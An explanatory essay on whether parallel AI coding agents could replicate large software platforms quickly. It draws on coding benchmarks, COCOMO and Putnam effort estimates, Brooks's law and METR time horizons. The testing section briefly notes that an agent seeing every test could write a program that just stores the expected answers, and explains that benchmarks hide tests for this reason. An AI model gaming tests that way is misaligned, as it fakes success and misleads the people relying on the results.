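# Could AI agents rebuild a large software platform in days, and what would that multiply?

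## What it would mean to replicate a platform in days

A software platform is a large software system together with the data, machines, operators and users that make it a working service. Payment processors, ride-hailing apps and online marketplaces all run on one. Companies build their platforms over many years, and a common measure of the work is the *engineer-year*, which is what one skilled software engineer does in a year. AI models can now do part of this work as *coding agents*, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, and a company can run many of them at once. Could agents working in parallel reproduce a platform in days, and what would an organisation gain from that ability?

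In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a 2026 test of how large a program an AI model can complete on its own, one agent rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours. The ride-hailing company Uber runs a far larger platform. In *Developing at Uber Scale*, Adl Tabatabai (2023) reported over 100 million lines in its main code repository and more than 4,500 engineers, who deployed new versions about 104,000 times a month. The code ran as some 5,000 separate services on 1.8 million processor cores and served 137 million customers a month.

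Uber's code has more than 6,000 times as many lines as gotree's. Line count is a crude measure of work, though, and the two programs also do different kinds of things. A gotree command reads a file and prints a result, while Uber has to find a driver immediately for a rider in one of 10,000 cities and then take the payment.

### Agents, subagents, tests and tokens

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) defines a software engineering agent as a language model plus a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets the model use a computer's command line. The model writes a command or a change to a file, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and this repeats until the model marks the task as done. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are widely used products of this kind.

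An agent can also start other agents. In Codex, according to *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), a main agent starts a *subagent* with a message that describes its job. The subagent works on the same files but keeps its own conversation, and it reports back when it finishes. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), which describes the same arrangement in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the separate conversations are useful for more than speed. They keep the details that a subagent collects out of the main agent's conversation, where they would crowd out what the main agent needs for its decisions.

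Agents working in parallel do well at tasks such as searching for information or hunting for security holes. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that correct answers are easy to recognise and nobody has to fit the pieces together afterwards. Large programs have neither property. Their parts share data and depend on one another, so someone has to join the work. The effort of dividing the work, communicating and joining the results is *coordination overhead*.

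Researchers mostly use *tests* to judge whether agents have succeeded. A test runs the program on some input and compares the result with the correct one. Agents also use tests while they work, since each failure shows them something to fix. But an agent that could see every test could write a program that merely stores the expected answers, so the makers of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) keep some or all of the tests back as *hidden tests*. Epoch AI withholds about a third of the tests in MirrorCode on average. Even a good set of hidden tests covers only some of what a program can do, as Yang, Lieret and colleagues point out, so a program with a perfect score may still differ from the original.

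*Tokens* are the units of text, often a few characters long, that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. Anthropic (2026) reports the cost of converting about a million lines of code from one programming language to another. The agents read 5.9 billion fresh tokens and wrote 690 million, which cost about $165,000 at list prices. A line of code is perhaps ten tokens long, so the finished program accounts for only a small part of the tokens written. Most of them must have gone on reasoning, reviews, corrections and discarded drafts.

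### Four readings of "replicate"

Replicating a system means producing software that does what the existing system does. How hard that is depends on what the agents start from and how we can tell whether they have succeeded. We can distinguish four readings, from easiest to hardest.

The easiest is *translating code one already has*, as in the million-line job above. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, used Claude Code to move it from the language Zig to the language Rust in less than two weeks. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before it replaced the old one, and 19 faults came to light afterwards. Anthropic says such work suits agents because the old code is a complete specification, different agents can translate its many files at the same time, and the old tests can check the result. Where an owner lacks good tests, the old program can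 stand in for them. Mike Krieger, also at Anthropic, had agents port an internal tool and compared the two versions' behaviour in seven realistic scenarios. But this approach requires the source code, so a company cannot use it to copy a competitor's platform.

The next kind of replication is *reproducing the behaviour of a program one can run*, where the agent can use the original but cannot read its code. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a working program and its documentation, has no internet access, and must write source code that behaves identically. The original serves as a *reference program* that the agent can run whenever it is unsure what should happen. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager questions. The agent must choose the language, how to divide the program into parts and how to store data, whereas an agent translating existing code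 can keep the original engineers' decisions. The gotree rebuild is an example of this kind of replication.

This reading fits a command-line tool much better than a platform like Uber. The tool gives the same output for the same input, and all of its behaviour can be inspected. An outsider trying to copy Uber by using it would see a price and an approaching car, but not the rules on Uber's servers that produced them, and the same request might get a different answer the next day.

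A third reading is *building a comparable product from a description*. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tests this with documents that are each detailed enough, in principle, for a developer to reproduce a code library without seeing its source. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a requirements document, a list of the commands and functions that the finished software must offer, and an empty folder. For example, software that reads a common type of settings file must let users supply their own method for handling decimal numbers, without affecting whole numbers. The agent gets credit for a task only if every hidden test passes, and the best of 18 combinations of model and agent software solved 15 of 17 tasks.

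That is a high score, but the descriptions are unusually good. Language models wrote them by working backwards from finished projects, with checks that each requirement matched something the real software does. The first 11 projects were also well known, and the models' training data very likely included their code. A company building a rival to an existing platform would start from something vaguer and have to work out the requirements as it went, though its product would not need to match the original in every detail.

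The most demanding meaning of replicating a platform is *running a comparable service for real users*. A well-documented case is Scion, the system in which Anthropic now stores its code and every change to it. *Anthropic's Scion*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, describes how seven engineers, with Claude writing most of the code, built Scion and several related tools and moved the whole company onto them in five months. A similar project at Google took a larger team over four years, though Google's problem was harder. The essay divides such a project into at least four phases: finding out what users need, designing and building, testing at full scale, and moving everyone across without interrupting their work. Only one of these phases is mainly writing code. Scion is strong evidence that agents can take years off a serious project, but it still took months, served only one company's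 staff and programs, and relied on existing cloud services to store its data.

A live platform also keeps changing while others copy it. Stripe's *Formatting an entire 25 million line codebase overnight* describes how the payments company ran an automatic formatter over 25 million lines of Ruby code in 2024. By the time of writing, the total had reached 42 million. A perfect copy of the 2024 code would now lack a large part of the product.

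### Effort and calendar time

Suppose a program has ten parts, each a week's work for one engineer. Someone must first spend a week on the design, and someone must spend a week at the end joining the parts. One engineer needs 12 weeks. Ten engineers need three weeks: one for the design, one for building the ten parts side by side, and one for joining them. If the parts cannot be divided further, a hundred engineers also need three weeks. The *effort* is still 12 engineer-weeks, or a little more once people have to talk to one another. The *calendar time*, the time between start and finish, falls as engineers are added until only the *serial work* is left, the steps that must follow one another.

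Tasks differ enormously in how much of the work must be done in sequence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, discusses this in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Counting every mention of a horse in *Anna Karenina* might take one reader ten hours, but 300 readers with a page or so each would finish in a minute or two. An hour spent tracking down one bug can't be divided at all, because each step depends on the last. Cotra suggests that very long software projects are closer to the horse count than one might think, because most of them are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents able to do the short tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers need no view of the whole might itself take two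 months.

Stripe's test system illustrates the difference between calendar time and effort. Running its roughly 1.2 million Ruby tests one after another would take four months, but engineers get their results in minutes. Stripe spreads the tests over many machines, which shortens the calendar time without changing the total effort. It also runs only the tests that a change could affect, about 5% on average, which reduces the effort itself.

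"Thousands of engineer-years in days" combines a claim about effort with a claim about calendar time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a platform took 3,000 engineer-years to build. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 6 million hours. Ten days contain 240 hours, so 25,000 agents working day and night at a human engineer's pace could supply the effort, as could 2,500 agents working ten times as fast. The longest chain of steps that must be done in order also has to fit into those 240 hours. Adding agents would not help with that, but faster agents or a plan with a shorter chain would.

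### Two senses of capability multiplication

An organisation that could do this would have multiplied its capability in one or both of two senses. The plainer one is labour: whoever runs the agents gets the output of a much larger engineering staff, and can start projects that it previously lacked the staff for. Something like this is already visible at Anthropic. *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* (2026), an article in the Japanese technology publication @IT, reports from Anthropic's own account that the average number of changes accepted into the company's shared code rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. This twelvefold rise need not mean twelve times as much useful software. Anthropic also says that writing code no longer limits its systems work or its research, and that it built Scion because the limit is now the tools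 that store, build and test the code.

The other sense is faster AI progress. Much of AI research is engineering, such as writing training software, running experiments and making models cheaper to operate. If agents speed up this work, better models may arrive sooner, and those models make better agents. Extra labour at a payments company doesn't improve the agents in this way, so the same ability could matter far more inside an AI laboratory.

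The strength of the loop depends on what else research needs. Cotra stresses that research takes judgement about which ideas to pursue, where AI systems still seemed weaker than human researchers in early 2026. It also needs time on GPUs, the processors that run AI models. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can build AI systems. In one of its tasks, agents write the software that serves a model to customers and are scored by income per GPU-hour. When the researchers required the use of subagents, the income of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol fell from $9.70 to $2.09. With GPT-6.1 Sol, every GPU experiment had to go through the main agent, which spent about 28% of its actions on coordination and completed 8 full-length test runs, against 21 when it worked alone. These figures compare single runs, and another attempt might come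 out differently, but it is plausible that extra agents don't help when they all have to wait for the same machine.

### What would have to be true

Agents could replicate a platform in days only if several conditions held at once. The platform has to contain as much labour as people suppose, though much of what thousands of engineers do each year is upkeep that a copy would not have to repeat. The work must divide into parts, with few enough steps that have to be done in sequence. Each agent has to finish its part reliably, because no human staff could check millions of lines in a week. The parts have to work once joined, so that extra agents add software and not just cost. Someone also has to pay for the tokens and have enough computing capacity to run all the agents in the same few days, which takes more hardware than spreading the same work over a year.

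How much each of these conditions matters depends on which of the four readings is meant. A company translating its own code already has a specification and usually some tests, so its main concerns are dividing the work and paying for it. A company that wants to run a rival service needs all of the conditions to hold. It also needs data, machines, staff to keep the service running, and customers, none of which agents can produce by writing code.

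A large speedup in AI progress also requires that engineering be what holds research back. If researchers mostly wait for GPU time, or for someone to decide which experiment is worth running, a laboratory might be able to copy a platform in a week and still see its models improve only somewhat faster than before.

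## How much labour large software systems contain

Companies rarely publish how much work went into their platforms, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can multiply the number of engineers by the years they worked, or count the lines of code and convert them into labour with a formula fitted to past projects.

### Counting engineers

Uber had more than 4,500 engineers in 2023, 14 years after its founding. If that number had grown evenly from zero, they would have put in about 31,500 engineer-years. Potvin and Levenberg (2016) reported in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* that Google's repository held about two billion lines of code in January 2015, had an 18-year history, and was shared by more than 25,000 developers. With the same even growth, Google's developers would have put in about 225,000 engineer-years. Neither company grew so evenly, and these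 totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A staff count covers everything the engineers did, including responding to emergencies, reviewing each other's code and building products the company later shut down. Much of the work is revision. In 2014 Google's developers changed about 15 million lines a week, or about 600 per developer, not counting generated files, imported open-source code or changes by automated systems. At that rate, they would take about two and a half years to change as many lines as the whole repository contains.

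Staff counts are based on real people, but they cannot separate the work on one system from the rest of a company's work, and they don't exist for software that volunteers wrote.

### Boehm's formulas

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the aerospace company TRW, devised the best-known method of turning lines into labour, the Constructive Cost Model or COCOMO. Boehm published it in a 1981 book and summarised it in an article written two years later, *Software Engineering Economics*. The model has two basic formulas:

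effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

calendar time in months = 2.5 × (effort in person-months)^0.38

A person-month is one person's work for a month, and the line count usually excludes comments and blank lines. Boehm fitted the constants to records of 63 projects. The constants above are for *organic* projects, in which people do familiar work under fairly loose constraints.

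For a program of 100,000 lines, the first formula gives 2.4 × 100^1.05, or about 302 person-months (25 engineer-years). The second formula gives a schedule of 22 months, which implies an average team of about 14 people. The exponent in the first formula is above 1, so large programs take more work per line than small ones, as one would expect if bigger teams have more coordination overhead. With an exponent of 0.38 in the second formula, doubling the effort lengthens the project by only 30%, because a larger project normally has more people working at once.

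Boehm gave other constants for harder projects. For *embedded* projects, which are ambitious, unfamiliar and tightly constrained, the basic formula uses 3.6 and 1.20, so the same 100,000 lines would take 904 person-months. For *semi-detached* projects, an intermediate class, it uses 3.0 and 1.12, which gives 521 person-months.

The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) describes a later version fitted to 161 projects. The coefficient in its effort formula is 2.94 instead of 2.4, and the exponent is 0.91 plus a hundredth of the sum of five project ratings. For an average large project the exponent is 1.15, so the model estimates that 100,000 lines take 587 person-months over about 30 months. The two versions are not quite comparable because COCOMO II counts logical statements, which may run over several lines.

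The effort figure covers work from design to the final testing of the combined parts, including project management and documentation. Programming is 42% to 48% of the total in the conventional process that the manual describes. The formula excludes defining the requirements, which typically adds another 6% to 8%, as well as database administration, computer operators and higher management. The USC Center for Software Engineering sets a person-month at 152 working hours, so an engineer-year here is 1,824 hours.

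The more detailed forms of the model also adjust for the people and the product. In Boehm's version, a project with analysts and programmers in the weakest category needs about four times the effort of one with both in the strongest. Leaving out these adjustments means assuming an average team.

### Published estimates

Most published figures for large systems concern Linux, because anyone can count its code. In *More Than a Gigabuck*, Wheeler (2001) counted 30,152,114 lines in Red Hat Linux 7.1, an operating system packaged with hundreds of applications, after removing duplicate files and automatically generated code. Wheeler applied the organic formula to each package separately, and the results added up to 7,956 engineer-years. At an average programmer's salary of $56,286, multiplied by 2.4 to cover overheads, this labour would have cost $1.07 billion.

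Treating all 30 million lines as a single program would have raised the estimate to about 10,100 engineer-years. Wheeler's choice to estimate the packages separately seems right for Linux, since different groups wrote most of them. The schedule is only 6.5 years because it is the formula's figure for the largest package, the *kernel* at the core of the operating system, and assumes that all the others are developed at the same time.

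*Estimating the Total Development Cost of a Linux Distribution* (McPherson, Proffitt and Hale-Evans, 2008) repeated Wheeler's analysis for the Linux Foundation with the same counting program. It counted 204.5 million lines in all 5,547 packages available for Fedora 9, a descendant of the system Wheeler measured. The organic formula gave 59,390 engineer-years and a cost of $10.8 billion.

Kernel code is harder to write than most application code, and Wheeler had argued in a later article that it needed a different formula. For the kernel alone, they therefore used constants of 4.65 and 1.12 in place of 2.4 and 1.05, which gave 7,557 engineer-years for 6.8 million lines. The organic constants would have given about 2,100. Wheeler had earlier used the organic formula on a 4.3-million-line kernel and got 1,303 engineer-years. The kernel had grown by 58% between the two counts, but the labour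 estimate had grown almost sixfold, mostly because of the change in constants.

Other estimates fall in the same broad range. The Linux Foundation later estimated that its collaborative projects represented 41,192 engineer-years of work, according to Linux Today's *The Linux Foundation Estimates the Total Costs of Collaborative Projects*. That is about 30 years of work for 1,356 developers.

Economists have used the method too. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou (2024) used COCOMO II to value widely used open-source software, excluding operating systems, at $4.15 billion, according to The Stack, a technology news site. This is the estimated cost of rewriting the packages once if they all disappeared. At the salary and overheads that McPherson and colleagues used, it would pay for about 23,000 engineer-years, though Hoffmann and colleagues may have assumed different wages. The paper's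 much better-known figure of $8.8 trillion is the estimated cost if every firm using the software had to write its own copy. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software*, disputes the larger number but accepts the use of COCOMO II for the smaller one.

### A platform of 30 million lines

Suppose a company's platform has 30 million lines of code. We can treat it as one program, or as 300 independent programs of 100,000 lines each. Real platforms fall between the two, because their services are separate programs that depend on one another. The table gives the effort in engineer-years.

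| Constants | 100,000 lines | 30 million lines as 300 programs | 30 million lines as one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic (2.4 and 1.05) | 25 | 7,600 | 10,000 |
| Semi-detached (3.0 and 1.12) | 43 | 13,000 | 26,000 |
| COCOMO II, average large project (2.94 and 1.15) | 49 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Embedded (3.6 and 1.20) | 75 | 23,000 | 71,000 |

The highest answer is more than nine times the lowest. At this size, a small change in the exponent has a large effect on the result. The size is also far outside the range the formulas were made for. In the COCOMO II manual's tables of how effort is typically divided, the largest program, classed as "very large", has 512,000 lines. Boehm recommended the organic constants only for products under 50,000 lines, and listed large, complex transaction-processing systems among the embedded projects. By that classification, a payments platform belongs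 in the bottom row.

But staff counts suggest the bottom row is much too high. Uber's 100 million lines, treated as one embedded program, would have taken 300,000 engineer-years. Even if Uber had employed all 4,500 engineers from the day it was founded, they would have worked only 63,000 engineer-years by 2023. The organic formula fits better, giving 36,000 engineer-years for a single program and about 23,000 for 5,000 equal services. The rough staff figure of 31,500 lies between them.

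Even the organic formula gives too high an estimate for Google. If the two billion lines are split into programs of 100,000 lines, the formula gives about 500,000 engineer-years, more than twice the staff estimate. The repository contains open-source code written elsewhere, which would account for part of the excess. Google's engineers may also have been more productive than the teams in Boehm's records because they had better languages and tools.

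Scaling the two staff estimates down to 30 million lines gives about 9,500 engineer-years at Uber's rate and about 3,400 at Google's. In *Estimating Software Costs*, Jones offers 500 Java statements per staff-month as an example of a rule of thumb, which would give 5,000, but warns against basing contracts or budgets on such rules. A reasonable guess for creating a platform of this size is therefore 3,000 to 10,000 engineer-years, and only the very largest systems would take tens of thousands.

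The USC Center for Software Engineering recommends that organisations refit at least the first constant to their own records, using five or more finished projects. Outsiders cannot do this for a company's software, so their published estimates rely on averages from projects that may have been quite different.

### Why a copy takes less work than the original

These figures are for creating the software, and copying it takes less work. For example, an agent rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line program, in 14 hours. The organic formula gives 44 person-months for creating a program of that size, or about four people working for ten months. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it, which is 11 to 95 times less work.

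Part of this gap comes from how the two figures were made. COCOMO's figure includes time spent on management and writing manuals, and reflects how people wrote software in the 1970s. Epoch AI's figure is a judgement about how long one person would take, and nobody has timed an engineer on the task. Even at Jones's higher rate of 500 lines a month, gotree would take 32 months to write, about eight times the top of Epoch AI's range.

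Much of the rest probably comes from knowing what to build. Boehm pointed out that a project without a complete specification could become any of a range of products with different costs, so early estimates can be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. The margin falls to a factor of two once the team has settled on a concept, 1.5 once it has written the requirements, and 1.25 once it has a checked design. Boehm set these ranges by judgement, but the pattern is plausible. Someone copying gotree starts near the end of this process, with the original as a reference.

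The original developers had to work all this out as they went. Yang, Lieret and colleagues collected 200 open-source programs for ProgramBench. The median program had 8,635 lines, 22 contributors, 646 recorded changes and an age of 7.9 years. The organic formula gives an estimate of 23 person-months for that many lines. Age is a poor measure of effort, since volunteers work in their spare time, but a program that has grown for eight years incorporates many user requests and second thoughts, and a copy benefits from them without the wait.

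Copying a platform also avoids repeating work that its original developers discarded. McPherson and colleagues call the omission of this work the biggest weakness of counting lines. They think changing and deleting code is the most expensive part of developing the Linux kernel, and little of that shows in the final count. Several groups may also write competing solutions to a problem, and the kernel accepts only one. COCOMO allows for some waste, since Boehm fitted it to the actual costs of whole projects, and USC's reference manual for the COCOMO II software describes an input for the percentage of code discarded when requirements change. But those allowances are for a single development project, and a platform may have gone through ten or twenty years of revisions.

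Some of the code that survives isn't worth copying either. Google has tools that find and delete *dead code*, which no program uses any more, and Potvin and Levenberg describe abandoned projects that engineers kept updating because the code was still in the repository. Google's developers also commonly keep the old and new versions of a feature, with a switch to choose between them, until they are sure of the new one. In Red Hat Linux 7.1, Wheeler found two word processors, two spreadsheets and two database systems. Drivers, the code that operates particular hardware, made up 57% of the kernel, and someone rebuilding the system for a single type of machine could leave most of them out.

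The parts of a copy still have to work together, and getting them to do so takes a larger share of the work as the program grows. For the hardest class of project, the COCOMO II manual puts joining the parts and testing the whole at 22% of development effort in a 2,000-line program and 34% in a 512,000-line one.

If the gotree ratio held for a platform that took 10,000 engineer-years to create, a copy would take between 100 and 900 engineer-years. The true figure is probably higher for an outsider, who cannot discover many of the platform's rules just by using it and would have to redo some of the original authors' work to figure them out. An owner translating its own code doesn't have this problem, so even the low end of the range may be reasonable.

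### Lines of code once machines write them

The formulas depend on a link between the number of lines and human effort. The USC Center for Software Engineering says the purpose of counting lines is to measure "the amount of intellectual work put into program development". That link has always been loose, partly because the same program takes more lines in some languages than in others. *Function points* are an alternative measure of size, based on what a program does for its users, such as the kinds of input it accepts and the files it keeps. By the averages in the COCOMO II manual, one function point takes 128 lines in C but only 53 in Java. A 100,000-line C program would thus be about 41,000 lines in Java, and the organic formula would estimate its effort at 120 person-months instead of 302.

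Such errors are limited when people write the code, because people don't usually write lines without a reason. An agent can produce ten thousand lines in the time a person takes to write a hundred, and it may use far more lines than the job needs. The million-line translation described earlier is an extreme case. The organic formula gives an estimate of about 280 engineer-years for the new code, although the agents took less than two weeks and people did very little of the work.

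COCOMO had rules for machine-produced code before AI agents existed. It counts only the instructions that a person gave to a code generator, and it estimates the work of automatic translation at a separate rate. Wheeler likewise left generated files out of the Linux count. Applying the generator rule to agents would mean counting only the prompts and specifications that people wrote, which might be a few thousand lines for a program of a million. That could be a fair measure of the human labour, but it would not measure the program's size.

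Counting code is also harder when models structure it differently from people. The models in ProgramBench tended to put everything in one file and write longer functions than human programmers do, so a copy might be much shorter or longer than the original but behave the same way. Counts of activity had become difficult to interpret even before coding agents. By 2015, automated systems were making 24,000 changes to Google's code on a typical workday, compared with 16,000 by people.

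A better measure of the labour in agent-built software is how long a skilled person would need to write a program that behaves the same way, as Epoch AI estimated for gotree. This is harder to estimate than a line count, and experts will disagree about it (Epoch AI's range was 2 to 17 weeks), but an agent cannot raise it by writing more code. When a company reports that its agents wrote a million lines in a week, we need to know what the program does and how well it works before we can estimate the engineer-years saved.

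## Whether parallel agents could shorten the calendar

A company that needs 10,000 engineer-years of work can't get it in a year by hiring 10,000 engineers. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, gave the classic explanation in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1974). He argued that the person-month is a misleading unit for large programs because it implies that people and months are interchangeable. That is true of picking cotton, where workers can split up a field and don't need to talk to one another, but not of large software projects.

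### Brooks's law

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," which Brooks admitted was a gross simplification. He illustrates it with three engineers who expect to finish a job of 12 person-months in four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, and the team completes only two person-months of work in that time. The five people then have one month to do seven person-months of work. Dividing the job into five parts instead of three also wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. Brooks reckoned that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

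Training effort grows in proportion to the number of new people, but communication can grow much faster. If every worker has to coordinate with every other, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that must keep in touch, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Suppose each colleague takes up 1% of a person's time. Each member of a ten-person team then loses 9% of their time, and the team does the work of 9.1 people. In a team of fifty, each person loses 49% and the team does the work of 25.5 people. In a team of a hundred, each person loses 99% and the team does the work of one person.

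Companies avoid most of this coordination by arranging the work so that most pairs of engineers never need to talk. Uber's 4,500 engineers form about 10 million pairs, and the company could not function if every pair had to coordinate. But companies still lose some time to coordination. Brooks cites Joel Aron of IBM, who compared nine large systems and found that programmers each produced 10,000 instructions a year where they had very few interactions, and 1,500 where they had many. The systems with many interactions may also have been harder to build, which would explain part of the gap. Brooks raises the same doubt about similar figures from Bell Labs.

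Some steps also have to wait for others, and Brooks thought this constrained debugging and system testing the most. His rule of thumb was to give a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code, a quarter to testing components and a quarter to testing the whole system. Under this rule, a tool that wrote all the code instantly would shorten a project by only a sixth. To shorten it much more, agents would also have to speed up planning and testing.

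### The price of a shorter schedule

Lawrence Putnam, who studied several hundred software projects in the 1970s, tried to measure how much extra effort a shorter schedule takes. Putnam, in *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate*, uses this equation:

lines of code = *C* × *K*^(1/3) × *t*^(4/3)

*K* is the total effort over the software's life in engineer-years, *t* is the development time in years, and *C* is a constant that reflects the tools and methods in use. Solving for effort gives *K* = (lines of code / *C*)³ / *t*⁴, so halving the development time takes 16 times the effort. The average team has to be 32 times as large, because it must put in that effort in half the time.

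Putnam works through the example of a 98,475-line system. Developing it over two years would take 23.6 engineer-years and cost $1.18 million. Finishing in 1.81 years, about ten weeks sooner, would take 35.4 engineer-years and cost $1.77 million. Putnam considered 1.81 years the minimum because he found a limit in the records on how much of a project's work could go on at once. In the equation, this limit is a ceiling on *K*/*t*³, which Putnam set at 15 for this kind of system. Together, the two formulas imply that the minimum time grows with the 3/7 power of the program's length, so the minimum for a program ten times as long is about 2.7 times as long. Putnam's company, QSM, says the minimum applies no matter how many people a manager assigns.

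The exponents are uncertain. Putnam's later account, QSM's *The Effort-Time Trade off*, describes the original projects as mostly batch programs, with a lot of assembly language and some Cobol, and says the equation "is not exact" because project data are fuzzy. Other estimating models use different exponents. The general pattern, that shortening a schedule takes more and more effort until it can't be shortened further, doesn't depend on the exact figure.

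If anything like the fourth-power law applied to agents, they could not rebuild a platform in days. Cutting a five-year project to ten days would multiply the effort by more than a billion, even if the law set no minimum time. Agents could therefore do it only if the causes of the law did not apply to them.

### Why agents might be different

The argument that agents could rebuild a large platform in days depends on four premises: that long projects can be divided into short tasks, that agents can do those tasks, that copies of an agent are cheap and immediately available, and that the parts will fit together and work.

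The premise about copies is the easiest to accept. Brooks quotes an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Labs that a large project can sustain staff growth of about 30% a year. At that rate, a team of 100 would take almost 18 years to reach 10,000. A company with enough computing capacity can start 10,000 agents in the time it takes to launch the software. Each agent still has to read its instructions and the relevant code, but no experienced colleague has to stop work to train it. Agents also work through nights and weekends, which gives them 8,760 hours a year against about 2,000 for an engineer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. They can also be cheap. Anthropic reported a cost of $165,000 for its million-line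 translation, about what a company might pay one engineer for a year.

Whether agents can do the short tasks depends on how short the tasks are and how often an agent is allowed to fail. METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In early 2026 the best public model had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

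A 50% success rate is enough only if someone notices the failures and another attempt would succeed. METR found that when a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of a little over two hours tried tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. If a platform were divided into 1,000 tasks and agents got 99% of them right, about ten would still be wrong, and someone would have to find them. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, especially where the results are hard to check.

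### Whether long projects divide

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes long projects as bundles of shorter tasks, based on the observation that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. The parts of an eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, keep affecting one another. A programmer working on the game's rules needs information about the graphics, so one person making many small decisions will probably finish faster than a team. For a month-long task, a design document and a list of jobs become worthwhile, and different people can build, say, an online shop's checkout and its stock-control page at the same time. Companies almost always split multi-year projects among teams.

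Cotra imagines how agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might split up such a project. Manager agents would spend their week dividing up the current goal, worker agents would each carry out one piece, and the written records would be good enough that no single agent needed to understand the whole. People also run projects this way, but keeping records bores them and their time is expensive, so agents could do far more documentation and tracking than a human team would tolerate.

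If this is right, the number of hours one person would need is a poor guide to how hard a project is. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed instead using the calendar time a large team would need. For the ten-part project described earlier, his measure would give three weeks instead of 12. The two measures have been close for METR's tasks, which range from a second to about 20 hours and were chosen because people can't easily split them. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. For a platform, the measures could differ enormously. Agents might complete thousands of engineer-years of work without being able to do any single task that takes a person a year.

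Cotra has doubts about this, partly because dividing the work would take time. It also helps if everyone has some sense of the whole, even in projects with a lot of formal tracking, and that sense is hard to write down. METR's results can't settle the question, because every task in its suite is self-contained, while most of the months-long work people do needs collaboration, as METR acknowledges.

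Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-created the product that became Google Docs, argues in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (Second Thoughts) that an engineer who finishes one part of a project also understands the problem better. The engineer may also have found a new way to test the code, or one of the many small hints that eventually lead to a new design. If a separate agent does that part and then discards its memory, those lessons are lost.

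Newman compares two projects. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, or one person-year of work, fixing problems as they came up and keeping the whole system in their heads. Scalyr, a service for analysing large volumes of log data, took dozens of engineers ten years, or about 100 person-years. Its engineers had to spot patterns in a month of failures and find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. After losing their largest customer, they spent months deciding what the product's real advantage was, then years rebuilding the system around it. Newman says the habits that worked on Google Docs would often have hindered the work on Scalyr. Newman therefore rejects the view, found in some forecasts, that an AI able to handle month-long projects could soon handle much larger ones by applying the same skills repeatedly.

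Newman's examples are weaker evidence against copying an existing system than against running a rival service. Scalyr's engineers spent much of their effort finding out what to build, which a company copying an existing system already knows. A company that wants to run a rival service still has to do the rest of the work, because it will face customers and failures that no description of the original mentions. A language model researcher replied to Newman's essay that AI research may be easier to automate than software engineering. In the researcher's experience, the average project lasts three or four months and even major ones rarely take more than nine.

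The claim about lost learning is also weaker for agents than for people. Agents can leave notes for their successors, and Lyu and colleagues found that sessions starting with existing code but no conversation history made faster early progress than a session that kept its history. However, those programs had a few thousand to tens of thousands of lines, and a platform has far more history to pass on.

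In November 2025, after hearing about small teams whose agents were building tools to improve their own tools, Newman described this confidence in *Hyperproductivity* as "shaken, but not yet broken" (Newman, 2025). All the examples were new, small projects, and Newman suspected that the teams were choosing work that suited their tools. This objection applies less to Anthropic's later project, Scion, because a whole company relies on it. But Scion was one project, and experienced people made the design decisions, so it doesn't show that agents can divide up a large project by themselves.

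### Joining and checking the parts

Even when the work is divided well, the pieces still have to fit together. According to recent research summarised in *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), teams of coding agents agree on where to edit but fail to coordinate on what to implement. Two agents might stay out of each other's files and still make different assumptions about whether a price includes tax. Wes McKinney, the creator of the data-analysis library pandas, has met this problem in practice. He writes in *The Mythical Agent Month* that Brooks's pairwise communication "changes shape" with agents. Separate sessions produce contradictory plans, and a person has to reconcile them.

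McKinney also found that as projects approached 100,000 lines, agents had written so much unnecessary code that later agents struggled to work around it. Agents had even more trouble at McKinney's employer, Posit, in codebases of over a million lines. This can't be a fixed limit, because the million-line translation from Zig to Rust passed all of its tests, but the old code had already settled that project's design. McKinney's complaint is that agents are good at producing code but can't reliably tell which complications a system needs, and a design document doesn't remove that weakness.

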